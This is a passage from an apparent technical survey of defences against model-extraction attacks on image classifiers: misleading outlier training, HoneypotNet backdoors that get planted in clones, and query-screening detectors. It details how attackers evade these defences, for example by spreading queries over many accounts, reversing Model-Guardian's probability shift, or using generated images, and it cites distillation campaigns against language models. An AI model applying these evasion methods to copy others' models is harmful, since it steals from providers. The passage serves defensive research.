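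Now suppose the attacker sends half the queries to −1 and +1, where the model has to answer correctly because honest users send the same inputs. The loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{4w}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-w}\big)$$

and its minimum is at $w\approx-0.43$, so the linear clone still learns the reversed rule. The distant queries lie four times as far from zero and pull four times as hard on $w$. The clone recovers only when more than 80% of the queries are near the real data.

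A clone with a cubic term, $ax+cx^3$, recovers much sooner because it can fit all four queries at once. For example, the score $x(13-x^2)/12$ gives the same classes as the defended model at −4, −1, +1 and +4.

| Queries | Clone | Clone accuracy at −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 and +4 only | Linear | 0% |
| −4 and +4 only | Cubic, starting from zero | 0% |
| Half near, half far | Linear | 0% |
| Half near, half far | Cubic | 100% |
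| More than 80% near | Linear | 100% |

The more flexible cubic clone can learn where the false answers begin, but only if the attacker sends queries near the real data. Image classifiers are very flexible, so the cubic clone is the better guide to a real attack. Guo and colleagues describe stealing as "generally inevitable" when the queries are close enough to the victim model's own data and the attacker can make enough of them.

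The 0% clone also protects the defender less than it appears to, because an attacker with one correctly labelled real input could discover that the clone is backwards, reverse all its answers and have a perfect copy. The defender would do better to answer A at both −4 and +4. A linear clone trained on those labels learns to output A for every input, so it is right half the time, and reversing its answers doesn't make it more accurate.

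The position of the switch also affects honest users. Suppose each class's inputs are normally distributed around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.25. With the switch at 3, almost no real inputs lie beyond it. If the defender moves it to 1.5, queries between 1.5 and 3 also get false answers, but so do 2.3% of honest queries. In a real model, the switch's position would partly depend on where the synthetic outliers lie.

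### The procedure

For an image classifier, the defender would work through six steps:

1. Train or reuse an encoder, and store the feature vectors it computes for the training images.
2. Sample outliers from low-likelihood regions around those vectors.
3. Decode the outliers into images, and discard any that show a class the model is supposed to recognise.
4. Give each remaining image a misleading target.
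5. Fine-tune the victim model on real images with their true labels and on decoded images with their misleading targets.
6. Check the model's utility, then attack it and measure the clone.

The encoder can be the victim model's own lower layers, as in VOS, or a separate network. A separate network is more practical if the defender plans to decode the samples into images, because the encoder must then produce vectors that an image generator accepts, as Du's encoder for Dream-OOD does.

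A sampler can also choose features by their distance from a class boundary instead of using likelihood directly. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-conditioned latent space like Dream-OOD's, but selects the features closest to the boundary between classes and pushes them across it. Training on the decoded results lowered the average miss rate for out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-100 from Dream-OOD's 40.31% to 10.67%. The method needs care in a defence against extraction, because a feature that crosses from beagle to basset hound may decode into an ordinary image of a basset hound, which should not get a misleading target.

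Decoding makes such errors easier to catch because a person can look at the images. The defender could inspect a random sample from each class and adjust the sampling distance accordingly. Decoded images also remain usable throughout fine-tuning, whereas feature vectors go out of date when the layers that produced them change. This is why Du and colleagues keep re-estimating the Gaussians in VOS during training.

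For a sampled vector $v$ and a decoder $G$, the image is $x'=G(v)$. If $t_i(x')$ is the target probability for class $i$, the penalty on that image is

$$R=-\sum_i t_i(x')\log V_i(x')$$

and it takes the place of the OOD penalty in the two-part training objective.

### Why the outliers should become images

VOS skips the decoding step and feeds its outliers to the classifier's last layer, which is linear:

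$$f(v)=W^{\top}v$$

The loss on this outlier can change the weights $W$, but it sends no training signal to the earlier layers, because the outlier never passed through them. Du and colleagues apply a matching loss to real examples, which trains the earlier layers, but only on in-distribution inputs. Unlike the outlier, an attack query goes through every layer.

Some sampled vectors may be ones that no image can produce. Suppose the model in the two-class example first computes $\tanh(x)$, which lies between −1 and 1. A real input at 1 becomes 0.76, and an attack query at 4 becomes 0.999. A latent outlier at 3 has a very low likelihood, but no input produces it. Training the last layer to give a false answer there therefore need not change any answer that an attacker receives.

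The opposite problem arises when the earlier layers give an unfamiliar image, such as a cat, almost the same features as a familiar one, such as a beagle. The last layer then has to give both almost the same answer. The defender can separate them only by changing the earlier layers, and outliers in feature space do not train those layers to do so.

If the last layer is linear, the scores at a class mean are the average of the scores at any two outliers equally far from it on opposite sides. If the layer assigns both outliers the same wrong class, it also assigns that class to the mean. If it gives both outliers uniform probabilities, the mean gets uniform probabilities too. A defender who wants to surround each class with false answers therefore needs at least one nonlinear layer above the outliers.

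The defender could also insert the outliers at an earlier layer, so that more of the network learns from them. Du and colleagues tried this for detection and found that the penultimate layer worked best, which they attribute to its more discriminative features.

Feature-space outliers can still be useful. VOS improved detection in tests where images entered at the input, so some of what the model learns from vectors carries over to images. The defender also doesn't necessarily have to retrain the whole network. Luan and colleagues trained only DNF's exits, and clone accuracy still fell. Those exits learned from features that generated images had produced at several depths of the network, which suggests that training on features that images can produce may matter more than retraining every layer.

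Detection experiments give conflicting results on whether images work better than vectors. In Du and colleagues' tests on an object detector, images from a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, gave an AUROC of 83.67%, practically the same as using no outliers and well below the 88.70% from VOS. Blended photographs gave 61% to 64% and made the detector worse at detecting objects. But *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes image-based methods as superior to VOS and NPOS, and Dream-OOD's results support this. The most likely reason for the change is that diffusion models make much better images than earlier generators. The 2024 paper also criticises Dream-OOD's way of embedding and normalising images for limiting the variety of its outliers, so a good decoder does not make up for a restrictive latent space.

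Decoding images takes a lot of compute, and *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) avoids some of it. It finds outliers by nearest-neighbour distance, as NPOS does, and runs them through Stable Diffusion, but trains on the generator's internal representation instead of the finished image. This may be sensible for detection, but a defender against extraction would probably have to decode the images, because the attacker sends images and the victim model has to answer them.

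### Uniform, wrong or random

The simplest target gives every class the same probability, as in outlier exposure. A trained network only approximates this, and the small differences between its probabilities may still rank the classes correctly. Rounding to two decimals can remove the ranking, since 0.104 and 0.097 both become 0.10. But if the provider returns only the top class, the small differences determine which class that is, so uniform targets give the defender little control over hard labels.

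An attacker can also tell from flat answers which queries the model doesn't recognise. They could then train an image generator to raise the victim model's highest probability, which would move its images towards inputs the model does recognise. An extra "none of the above" class would have the same drawback. It also did worse at detecting outliers in tests by Du and colleagues, with a miss rate of 65.25% against 47.53% for their usual loss.

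Confident wrong answers are harder to spot, but some kinds are easy to undo. Suppose the defender swaps classes according to a fixed list, so that beagle becomes pug and pug becomes poodle. The clone's accuracy could be close to zero, but an attacker with one correctly labelled photograph of each breed could work out the list and restore every label. With ten equally common classes, each swapped answer still carries $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits about the class that an undefended model would have chosen, as much as the unswapped answer does.

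Choosing a random wrong class for each query removes most of that information. For $K$ equally common classes, each answer then carries

$$\log_2\frac{K}{K-1}$$

bits, which is about 0.15 for ten classes. For two classes it is a full bit, because an answer that is always wrong identifies the right one. Even with ten classes, the leak adds up over many similar queries, since the class that never appears is the one the undefended model would have chosen. The defender can close it by choosing from all the classes, including the right one, so that the answers are correct exactly as often as chance would make them. A target that is occasionally right is therefore safer than one that is always wrong.

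The network still has to learn these targets and apply them to queries it has never seen. If the defender draws a new random class each time an outlier appears in training, the average loss is the same as for a uniform target, and the network learns to give every class equal probability. If each outlier keeps one random class throughout, the network can memorise the training outliers but has no pattern to apply to other images. Useful targets therefore need to follow a regular pattern that is unrelated to the true classes.

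The published defences take the patterns for their false answers from other networks, such as DNF's first exit, the untrained clone in Isolation and Induction and the misinformation model in Adaptive Misinformation. Any network given the same image may pick up some of the same features, so none of these sources guarantees that the false answers are unrelated to the true ones. The defender would have to measure how well the defended model's answers predict the undefended model's answers on held-out outliers.

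The target also has to change the top class. Deceptive Perturbation, a defence that Kariyappa and Qureshi compared with their own method, alters the probabilities but keeps the top class, and Guo and colleagues note that it fails against attackers who use hard labels (the top class alone). However, according to *ADS-C*, attackers can train a recovery network, such as D-DAE, to reverse defences that perturb each input's answer in the same way every time. A recovery network can restore only information that survives in the answers, so it would be easier to reverse a list that swaps each class for another than a pattern unrelated to the original answers.

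### A planted backdoor

The defender can give the clone a hidden flaw instead of making it inaccurate. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from MeCo's designers) trains the victim model to answer in a way that plants a *backdoor* in any clone. A backdoored classifier works normally until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in an image. It then returns a class chosen by whoever planted the backdoor.

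Backdoors usually enter a model through training images that contain the trigger. The defender cannot add such images, because the attacker picks the images used to train the clone. HoneypotNet instead uses a *universal adversarial perturbation*, a single pattern that pushes a network towards the same answer when added to almost any image. Such patterns often work on several networks. The aim is to shape the victim model's probabilities on clean images so that a clone trained on those probabilities becomes sensitive to the pattern.

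Only the last layer changes. The defender replaces it with a *honeypot layer*, a linear layer $H$ on top of the frozen features, and repeats three steps for 30 rounds:

1. Train a small clone, called the shadow model, on the honeypot layer's answers to a set of stand-in queries.
2. Adjust the trigger, a small square near the upper-left corner of the image, until the shadow model assigns images that contain it to the target class.
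3. Adjust the honeypot layer so that it agrees with the original model on clean images and returns the target class on images with the trigger.

With $F$ for the original model, $\delta$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the target class, the loss in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(H(x),F(x)\big)+\ell\big(H(x+\delta),y_t\big)\big]$$

The stand-in queries were 5,000 photographs from CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, while the attackers queried with ImageNet. The defender doesn't need the original training data or have to guess which queries are malicious. Wang and colleagues assume that attack queries look the same as honest ones, so their method does not depend on out-of-distribution queries. Synthetic outliers could replace the CC3M photographs, but nobody has tried that.

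The HoneypotNet paper tests five attacks with 30,000 queries each. The table shows results for two of them, Knockoff Nets and Black-Box Dissector, the second of which was designed for hard labels. Each pair of figures gives the percentage without HoneypotNet, then with it. "Triggered" is the share of images containing the trigger that the clone assigned to the target class.

| Victim model's task | Clone accuracy, Knockoff Nets | Triggered, Knockoff Nets | Clone accuracy, hard labels | Triggered, hard labels |
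|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96 → 82.28 | 12.47 → 59.35 | 76.64 → 74.97 | 9.47 → 78.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.66 → 50.59 | 0.90 → 85.71 | 40.02 → 38.81 | 0.60 → 80.05 |
| 200 bird species | 61.25 → 60.04 | 0.14 → 78.31 | 33.04 → 30.50 | 0.76 → 92.35 |
| Everyday objects | 73.25 → 69.03 | 0.47 → 79.13 | 50.50 → 47.95 | 0.28 → 78.98 |

The clone learns the backdoor even when the attacker gets only hard labels, which weaken many other defences. The backdoor also worked in clones with other architectures. For example, when the attacker trained a DenseNet-121 instead of the victim model's ResNet-34, the trigger still worked on 51.68% to 65.46% of images. In tests on CIFAR-10 clones, neither a method for detecting backdoors nor one for pruning the responsible neurons removed it.

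But the clone stays almost as accurate as before, losing at most about four points in these tests. Wang and colleagues write that HoneypotNet disrupts the clone's functionality, yet their own comparison of defences lists it as not hindering extraction. The disruption occurs only when someone adds the trigger to the clone's inputs. If a thief opens the clone to the public, the owner can send it triggered images, show that it is stolen and perhaps embarrass the thief. A thief who uses the clone privately, or an attacker who wants it only for planning further attacks, loses very little.

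The honeypot layer also creates a risk for the owner, because the loss trains the deployed model to respond to the trigger. Anyone who discovers the trigger can use it against that model. An attacker might find it by searching a clone for patterns that produce the same class on every image, which is how the defender made it. Wang and colleagues say the backdoor adds no security risk because it exists only in the honeypot layer, but honest users get their answers from that layer.

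A defender who wants to stop the clone from working needs the victim model to answer the attacker's queries falsely. A defender who expects to find the clone on the market may prefer a backdoor, which works even if the queries are in-distribution. Combining the two methods might not help, because a clone that learns very little from the victim model may not learn the backdoor either.

### Fine-tuning and checking

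Decoded images carry a risk in fine-tuning that purely numerical outliers do not. Generated images often differ slightly in texture from photographs, and the network could learn to give false answers to anything that looks generated. It would then pass every test on decoded outliers but still answer a Knockoff Nets attacker, who sends real photographs, almost as an undefended model would. The defender can make this shortcut useless by also decoding ordinary vectors from the centre of each class and training on those images with their correct labels, so that the generated texture appears with both correct and false labels. Adding similar images raised the classifier's accuracy in Dream-OOD's experiments, which suggests that they would do no harm here.

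Average accuracy can hide harm to honest users who submit unusual images. If the defended model gives false answers to half of the least typical 1% of images, its overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. The defender should therefore measure accuracy separately on the real test images with the lowest likelihood, since these lie closest to the synthetic outliers.

VOS reduced the number of correct answers on CIFAR-10 by 16 in a test set of 10,000 images. That net loss could come from 16 new mistakes, or from 216 new mistakes and 200 corrections. Comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two cases. New mistakes matter more with misleading targets because the model may make them with high confidence.

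To measure protection, the defender has to try to clone the model. A fair test would use both real photographs and a data-free generator, with both soft and hard labels. It would also include an attacker who can use a few correctly labelled images to undo a systematic label swap. Finally, it would repeat the fine-tuning with public photographs and with patterns from an untrained generator, keeping the network and the targets the same. Without that comparison, the defender couldn't tell whether the latent sampling contributed to a fall in clone accuracy or the misleading targets caused all of it.

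## Would it be better to screen queries than to retrain the model?

A provider can also leave the victim model unchanged and put a detector in front of it. The detector scores each query, and the provider refuses or falsifies the answer when the score crosses a cut-off. Adaptive Misinformation partly works this way, using the maximum softmax probability as its score, but the defender must retrain the victim model to make that score useful. Four newer detectors use other signals and need no change to the victim model.

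### Signals in a single image

SAME uses *reconstruction error*. The defender trains an autoencoder on the victim model's training images, hiding parts of each image and making the network restore the whole. The network then restores familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. This signal is weak against Jacobian-based augmentation, whose queries are slightly altered copies of real images. The defender therefore also trains a second classifier $F$ to reproduce the victim model's answers from restored images. If $\hat x$ is the restored version of $x$, the score is

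$$S(x)=\alpha\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert V(x)-F(\hat x)\rVert^2$$

On slightly altered copies the two classifiers tend to disagree, which raises the right-hand term.

SAME needs only the victim model's training data. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *SAME*, a cut-off that caught 95% of attack queries also flagged 44.0% of honest queries for Knockoff Nets, 56.7% for Jacobian-based augmentation and 12.5% for the 2020 generator attack. A classifier trained with outlier exposure flagged 60.8%, 64.4% and 44.3%. SAME flagged fewer honest queries each time, but no provider could refuse 44% of its honest customers' queries. A more lenient cut-off would spare many of them but let more attack queries through. Each image also has to pass through two extra networks, and the tests do not include the delay per query.

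FlowGuard uses likelihood. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, fit a normalising flow to in-distribution images and block any query whose likelihood is below a cut-off. Their flow moves an image $x$ gradually to a latent vector $z_0$, along a path set by the differential equation $dz/dt=f(z,t)$. The likelihood is

$$\log p(x)=\log p_{\mathcal N}(z_0)-\int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt$$

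where the integral adds up how much the flow expands or compresses space along the path. Outlier synthesis draws training samples from low-likelihood regions, whereas FlowGuard only checks whether a query falls in one.

In a test with 200 attack queries and 200 honest CIFAR-10 images, FlowGuard caught 96.5% of the queries from MAZE and all of those from DisGUIDE, but it also flagged 17% of the honest images. If one query in a hundred came from an attacker, the provider would block about 17 honest queries for every attack query it stopped. A lower likelihood cut-off would have flagged fewer honest images while still catching nearly all of DisGUIDE's queries, because nearly all honest images had higher likelihoods than nearly all of those queries. The likelihoods of MAZE's queries overlapped more with those of honest images.

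Schwarzer and colleagues designed FlowGuard for models that detect intrusions in energy networks, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10, with one run per condition. They don't report how much delay it adds. It may be slow, because solving the equation means running a large network repeatedly for each query. They also note that generative models sometimes give outlying images a higher likelihood than their own training data. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can rate images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. FlowGuard might therefore let through house numbers, which Truong and colleagues used to make a moderately accurate CIFAR-10 clone.

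Model-Guardian looks for traces that image generators leave behind. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, pass each query through a network that had learned to tell generated images from real ones. They add up its outputs $u_i$ and compute how the sum changes with each pixel:

$$g=\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_i u_i(x)$$

This gradient drops most of the picture's content and keeps the pixels that help distinguish real images from generated ones. Three detectors then examine it, each trained on the gradients of 20,000 real and 20,000 synthetic images. The synthetic images came from a data-free attack, a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. If any detector classifies the image as synthetic, the provider treats the query as an attack.

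On single images, Model-Guardian caught an average of 94.9% of queries from seven data-free attacks and flagged 4.1% of legitimate ones. Computing the gradient takes 77 milliseconds for a 256-by-256 image, and running the three detectors takes more time. Training the detectors on images instead of gradients lowered the detection rate to 72.5%.

Because Model-Guardian's signal comes from how an image was made, a real photograph of an unusual object should pass. This helps honest users, but a Knockoff Nets attacker who sends real photographs would probably pass too. An honest customer who sends computer-generated pictures would look like an attacker, though Yang and colleagues assume that honest users send natural images.

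### Signals in an account's recent queries

One odd picture says little about who sent it, but a run of odd pictures from the same account says more. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, built the D-ADD defence on this idea. The defender computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the training images' features for each class $c$. For each account, the provider stores the features of the latest $N$ queries, groups them by predicted class and computes the same statistics, $\mu'_c$ and $\Sigma'_c$. The distance for one class is

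$$d_c=\lVert\mu_c-\mu'_c\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c+\Sigma'_c-2\big(\Sigma_c\Sigma'_c\big)^{1/2}\Big]$$

and the account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of stored queries in each class. A customer who sends only pictures of ships is therefore compared only with ships. When the score is too high, the provider returns a random label.

D-ADD requires no training and no examples of attacks. It adds less than 5 milliseconds per query, and storing 64 queries takes 64 kilobytes per account. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clone accuracy from between 87% and 91% to between 10.3% and 10.9% against Knockoff Nets, the 2020 generator attack and DFMS-HL, which is barely better than guessing among ten classes. The victim model lost no accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the clones reached at most 5.2%.

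These clones are far less accurate than clones of the retrained models, but the attacker sent every query from one account. Mei and colleagues also tried mixing 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images evenly into the attack. The clone's accuracy rose to 25.9%, but a clone trained on the 5,000 real images alone reached 70.8%, so an attacker with that many real images would do better to send only those.

### Honest users with unusual pictures

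Most tests of these defences use the victim model's own test set as the honest queries. Real customers' images differ from that set in camera, background and subject, so Mei and colleagues simulated honest users of a CIFAR-10 model with STL-10, a collection of larger photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For a digit classifier, they used USPS, another collection of handwritten digits.

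The table shows the percentage of attack queries accepted when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of honest queries. The paper calls this the false positive rate because it counts honest queries as positives. "Confidence" is a detector that uses the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The revised version comes from the extended paper, *D-ADD*, and moves each query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes to which the model assigns high probability.

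| Victim model's task | Honest queries | Confidence | D-ADD | D-ADD, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 34.46 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | 57.80 | 1.07 | 5.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | 57.72 | 1.83 | 3.03 |
| Handwritten digits | Digit test images | 5.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Handwritten digits | USPS, ten classes | 56.81 | 8.04 | 1.99 |
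| Handwritten digits | USPS, three classes | 57.58 | 14.47 | 5.83 |

The model is less confident about STL-10 photographs than about CIFAR-10 ones, so a provider who screens by confidence has to lower the cut-off to keep accepting 95% of honest queries. More than half of the attack queries then get correct answers. D-ADD degrades much less because it averages over 16 queries. The revision, which was meant to help with unusual honest queries, helped with digits but not with STL-10.

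If the provider instead keeps the cut-off that suited CIFAR-10 test images, some of the STL-10 photographs sent by honest users would fall below it. Mei and colleagues do not report how many, but a rough calculation from their figures, assuming bell-shaped scores, gives between a fifth and a quarter. A defence like Adaptive Misinformation would deliberately give those users wrong labels for ordinary pictures of ships and trucks. The model would have misclassified some of these pictures anyway, since unsure answers are wrong more often. Outlier exposure would also change the numbers, and the test did not include any retrained model.

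Published accuracy figures for retrained models mostly don't measure this harm. Kariyappa and Qureshi treat anyone who sends an OOD input as malicious, and they measure utility only on in-distribution images. Active watermarking is an exception. It lost less than one point of accuracy on somewhat unfamiliar photographs, but its training outliers were patterns that look nothing like photographs. Outliers from low-likelihood regions of a latent space lie much closer to the real data, so training on them would probably give false answers to more honest users.

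Screening can harm the same people. SAME's best result against Knockoff Nets was on handwritten digits, where a cut-off that caught 95% of attack queries flagged only 1.3% of honest ones. The attack queries were also handwritten digits, from the EMNIST collection, so an honest customer with digits like those would have had 95% of them flagged. D-ADD avoided this problem in its test partly because the attacker of the digit classifier sent pictures of clothing. It relies on honest queries resembling the training data more than attack queries do, and no detector that measures such resemblance can work when the opposite is true.

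A false alarm can do more harm if the model returns a misleading answer than if the provider refuses the query. Suppose a clinic uses a hospital's eye-disease model, and retinal scans from the clinic's new camera differ enough from the training data to trigger a false alarm. If the provider refuses a scan, the clinic can ask a doctor to read it. A model trained to mislead would return a wrong disease grade, perhaps with high confidence, and the clinic might treat the patient based on that grade.

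### Attackers with many accounts

A retrained victim model gives the same protection no matter how many accounts the attacker uses. SAME and FlowGuard share this advantage because they check each query separately. One of Kariyappa and Qureshi's objections to detectors that store query histories is that colluding users can evade them.

D-ADD is exposed to this, and new accounts make it worse. The provider fills each new account's window with training images so that honest newcomers get correct answers, but this also makes an attacker's first few queries look harmless. If an account could send four queries before its score rose too far, an attack with 50,000 queries would need 12,500 accounts. *D-ADD* acknowledges the problem but argues that creating thousands of accounts is costly and that providers can limit sign-ups. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)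 describes campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its language models.

Model-Guardian checks images individually, but much of its protection comes from closing accounts. Once an account has sent 50,000 queries, the provider closes it if more than half looked synthetic. Yang and colleagues allowed their CIFAR-10 attackers 20 million queries, so an attacker with a single account lost access after sending 0.25% of them. This helps explain why clones from all seven attacks ended with 10.6% to 14.9% accuracy. When the provider altered the probabilities without using detection, the DisGUIDE clone reached 61.2%. An attacker with 400 accounts could send all 20 million queries, and Yang and colleagues say their method cannot resist collusion.

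The clearest experiment on this point makes detectors that rely on account histories look weaker than they are. Schwarzer and colleagues tested PRADA, a 2019 detector that checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. It caught 84% of MAZE queries when they came from one account and none when the attacker used 100 accounts. But the attacker sent only 200 queries in total, or two per account, which is too few for any test of this kind. FlowGuard's detection rate stayed the same because it ignores who sent each query.

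Providers can also look for accounts that act together. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far queries' features deviate from normal and uses a classifier to look for similar deviations across accounts. Its reliability is unclear, since Schwarzer and colleagues found that it flagged 53% of honest queries, while Yang and colleagues, who judged queries in batches, measured a false-positive rate of at most 4%. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) can test pooled traffic from many accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that on chat traffic, per-account monitors caught almost no campaigns spread over many accounts, and honest customers evaluating a model looked like attackers copying it.

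### Costs and corrections

The table compares the four detectors with victim models retrained to mislead.

| Defence | What the defender trains | Stored per account | Added delay per query | Response to a suspicious query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAME | Autoencoder and second classifier | Nothing | Not reported | Refusal, or a computing puzzle before the answer |
| D-ADD | Nothing | Features of recent queries | Under 5 ms | Random label |
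| Model-Guardian | Three detectors | Counts of all and suspicious queries | 77 ms for the gradient alone | Flatter probabilities, then account closure |
| FlowGuard | Flow model | Nothing | Not reported | Refusal |
| Retrained victim model | All or part of the victim model | Nothing | From none to a second network's running time | False or inconsistent answer |

Screening avoids retraining the victim model, but only D-ADD requires no training at all. FlowGuard's flow trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and SAME's autoencoder for 500. Some defences inside the victim model need less training than that, such as DNF, which trains only its exits. Screening has a larger advantage when the provider updates the victim model, because a defence inside the model has to be trained again. FlowGuard's flow can stay as it is because it never uses the victim model, and D-ADD needs only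 new class statistics.

When a query is refused, an honest user learns that something went wrong, but so does an attacker, who can discard the refused queries and train the clone on the rest, all of which have correct labels. If FlowGuard missed 3.5% of 10 million MAZE queries, the attacker would still collect 350,000 correct answers. Returning false answers instead of refusals would spoil the whole set, because the attacker could not easily tell which answers were false. Honest users could not easily tell either, so false answers are dangerous to them.

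As a compromise, SAME makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before returning the correct answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the score rises. An honest customer who triggers a false alarm loses some time, while an attacker has to solve millions of puzzles.

Model-Guardian keeps the top class correct. It adds the same amount, 0.5 in the main tests, to every class's probability and rescales the total to one. With ten classes, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.23 and a probability of zero becomes 0.08. Customers who need only the label lose nothing. But attackers who use hard labels lose nothing either, and the others can reverse the change. For $k$ classes, the smallest returned value $m$ usually belongs to a class whose original probability was close to zero, so the added amount is roughly

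$$r=\frac{m}{1-km}$$

and the attacker can then recover all the original probabilities.

D-ADD's random labels are easier to notice than a retrained model's false answers. A customer who sends the same picture twice may get two different labels from D-ADD, whereas Adaptive Misinformation returns the same wrong label each time. But one false alarm can do more damage under D-ADD, because while the account's score stays too high, every answer is random, even for pictures the model would classify correctly.

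A provider can correct a detector's mistakes without changing the victim model. It could run the detector for a month without acting on the scores, have staff check a sample of the suspicious queries, and then choose a cut-off. If a customer complains, the provider can exempt the account and rerun their pictures through the unchanged model. Adaptive Misinformation allows some of this, since the provider can change its cut-off. With the diverse ensemble or DNF, the false answers come from the trained networks, and the provider has no record of which customers received them. To correct those answers, the provider would have to keep a copy of the original model and rerun every query it had stored.

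## What happens when the attacker's queries look like real data?

A model trained to give false answers outside its distribution still has to answer correctly inside it, so it offers no protection against an attacker whose queries look like those of legitimate users. Defenders usually assume that such attackers are rare. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, from August 2026, still states this assumption.

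### Why an attacker might lack real data

Cheng and colleagues reject the assumption but give two reasons why others accept it. An interface returns only answers, which reveal little about the training data, and companies keep that data private. A further, economic argument is that someone who already has plenty of in-distribution data has less reason to copy a model.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares the cost of querying a CIFAR-10 model with the cost of labelling the data. A commercial service would label all 60,000 images for $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who needs 20 million synthetic queries saves money only if each one costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 real images could pay up to $0.80 per query without spending more than it costs to label the full dataset. But the service would label those 3,000 images for about $120, so this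 attacker has little reason to attack the model.

The argument is weaker where labels cost more than images. A clinic may have thousands of retinal scans but no specialist with time to grade them, and a hospital's model would grade them cheaply. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a case where the model may be the cheapest source of labels. The argument also doesn't cover reconnaissance, which they leave out of their study. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs the victim model's own answers, even with a perfectly labelled dataset. Cheng and colleagues add that owners now train large models on broad public data and that attackers can collect similar data.

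Blind search for in-distribution inputs seems hopeless, but the published estimate of its success rate is unreliable. Shafran and colleagues counted a random image as in-distribution if the victim model was more than 90% confident about it. For CIFAR-10, 59% of random images passed this test. When they lowered the model's confidence by halving its raw scores, the share fell to 0.00001%. The real data distribution was the same in both cases, so the test mostly measures the model's confidence.

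### Removing the value of other queries

Shafran and colleagues then measured how much in-distribution data helps an attacker by providing part of the victim model's own training set. On CIFAR-10, where the victim model was 95.54% accurate, a clone trained on 10% of the images reached 79.21% and one trained on half of them reached 92.09%. The attacker could also query the victim with other images until the total matched the size of the full training set. With 1% of the real images, adding photographs of house numbers brought the clone to 75.33%. With half of the real images, no source of extra queries improved the clone by more than 1.4%.

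To find out what the extra queries contribute, they changed the victim model's answers to them. When the model's confidence in a query fell below a cut-off, a fake model answered instead. It worked in three steps:

1. It compared the image's features with 50 reference points, five for each class, and found the nearest one.
2. It replaced that point's class with another, following a fixed random list.
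3. It returned class scores like those the victim model gives to real images of the replacement class.

The false answers therefore looked as confident as genuine ones, and similar images got the same wrong class. Clone accuracy then fell close to, and sometimes below, what the attacker could get from the real images alone, without the extra queries.

This is encouraging for a defence that changes only OOD answers, but such a defence can at best remove what the attacker gains from OOD queries. An attacker with 10% of the training data still gets a clone with about 79% accuracy. Distorting the probabilities on real images would not help much either, because clones trained on real images did about equally well with soft labels, hard labels and the true labels. The attacker was using the victim model to label images, and honest users need the same labels.

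A theorem by Cheng and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Let $P$ be the real data, $Q$ the attacker's queries and $\mathcal L$ the gap between two answers. Then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\mathcal L(V(x),C(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\mathcal L(V(x),C(x))\big]\Big|\ \le\ 2\rho L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

where $\rho$ and $L$ limit how quickly the loss and the two models can change, and $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that samples from $Q$ would have to move to become samples from $P$. Cheng and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a defender should push the two distributions apart. It doesn't support that, because a larger upper bound allows a larger gap without forcing one. It is more informative when the queries approach the real data. The right-hand side then shrinks to zero, and a clone that matches the victim model on the queries must also match it on real inputs.

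The fake model resembles Adaptive Misinformation, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of defences that give false answers when confidence is low. However, the victim model had no OOD training, and switching to false answers harmed honest users badly at strict settings. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent, with the model's raw scores halved as in the main experiments.

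| Confidence cut-off | Honest queries sent to the fake model | Victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.5 |
| 75 | 7.4 | 91.4 |
| 90 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| 95 | 40.5 | 60.4 |
| 99 | 99.7 | 2.3 |

Shafran and colleagues present the fake model as a measurement tool, not a defence. A victim model trained with outlier exposure should be better at separating real images from out-of-distribution (OOD) queries and lose less accuracy. But OOD training wouldn't change the model's answers to real images, and the attacker needed those answers most.

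### Realistic queries from image generators

An attacker without photographs can now use an image generator to make pictures of the victim model's classes, whose names are usually public. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Stable Diffusion. They made a few hundred images per class, added thousands of noisy copies, and discarded unusual ones. They trained clones on these images and, for comparison, on the victim model's actual training set and on random noise. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

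| Victim model's task | Victim model | Clone, generated images | Clone, real training set | Clone, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 85.3 | 38.3 |
| Skin cancer | 92.3 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 82.3 |

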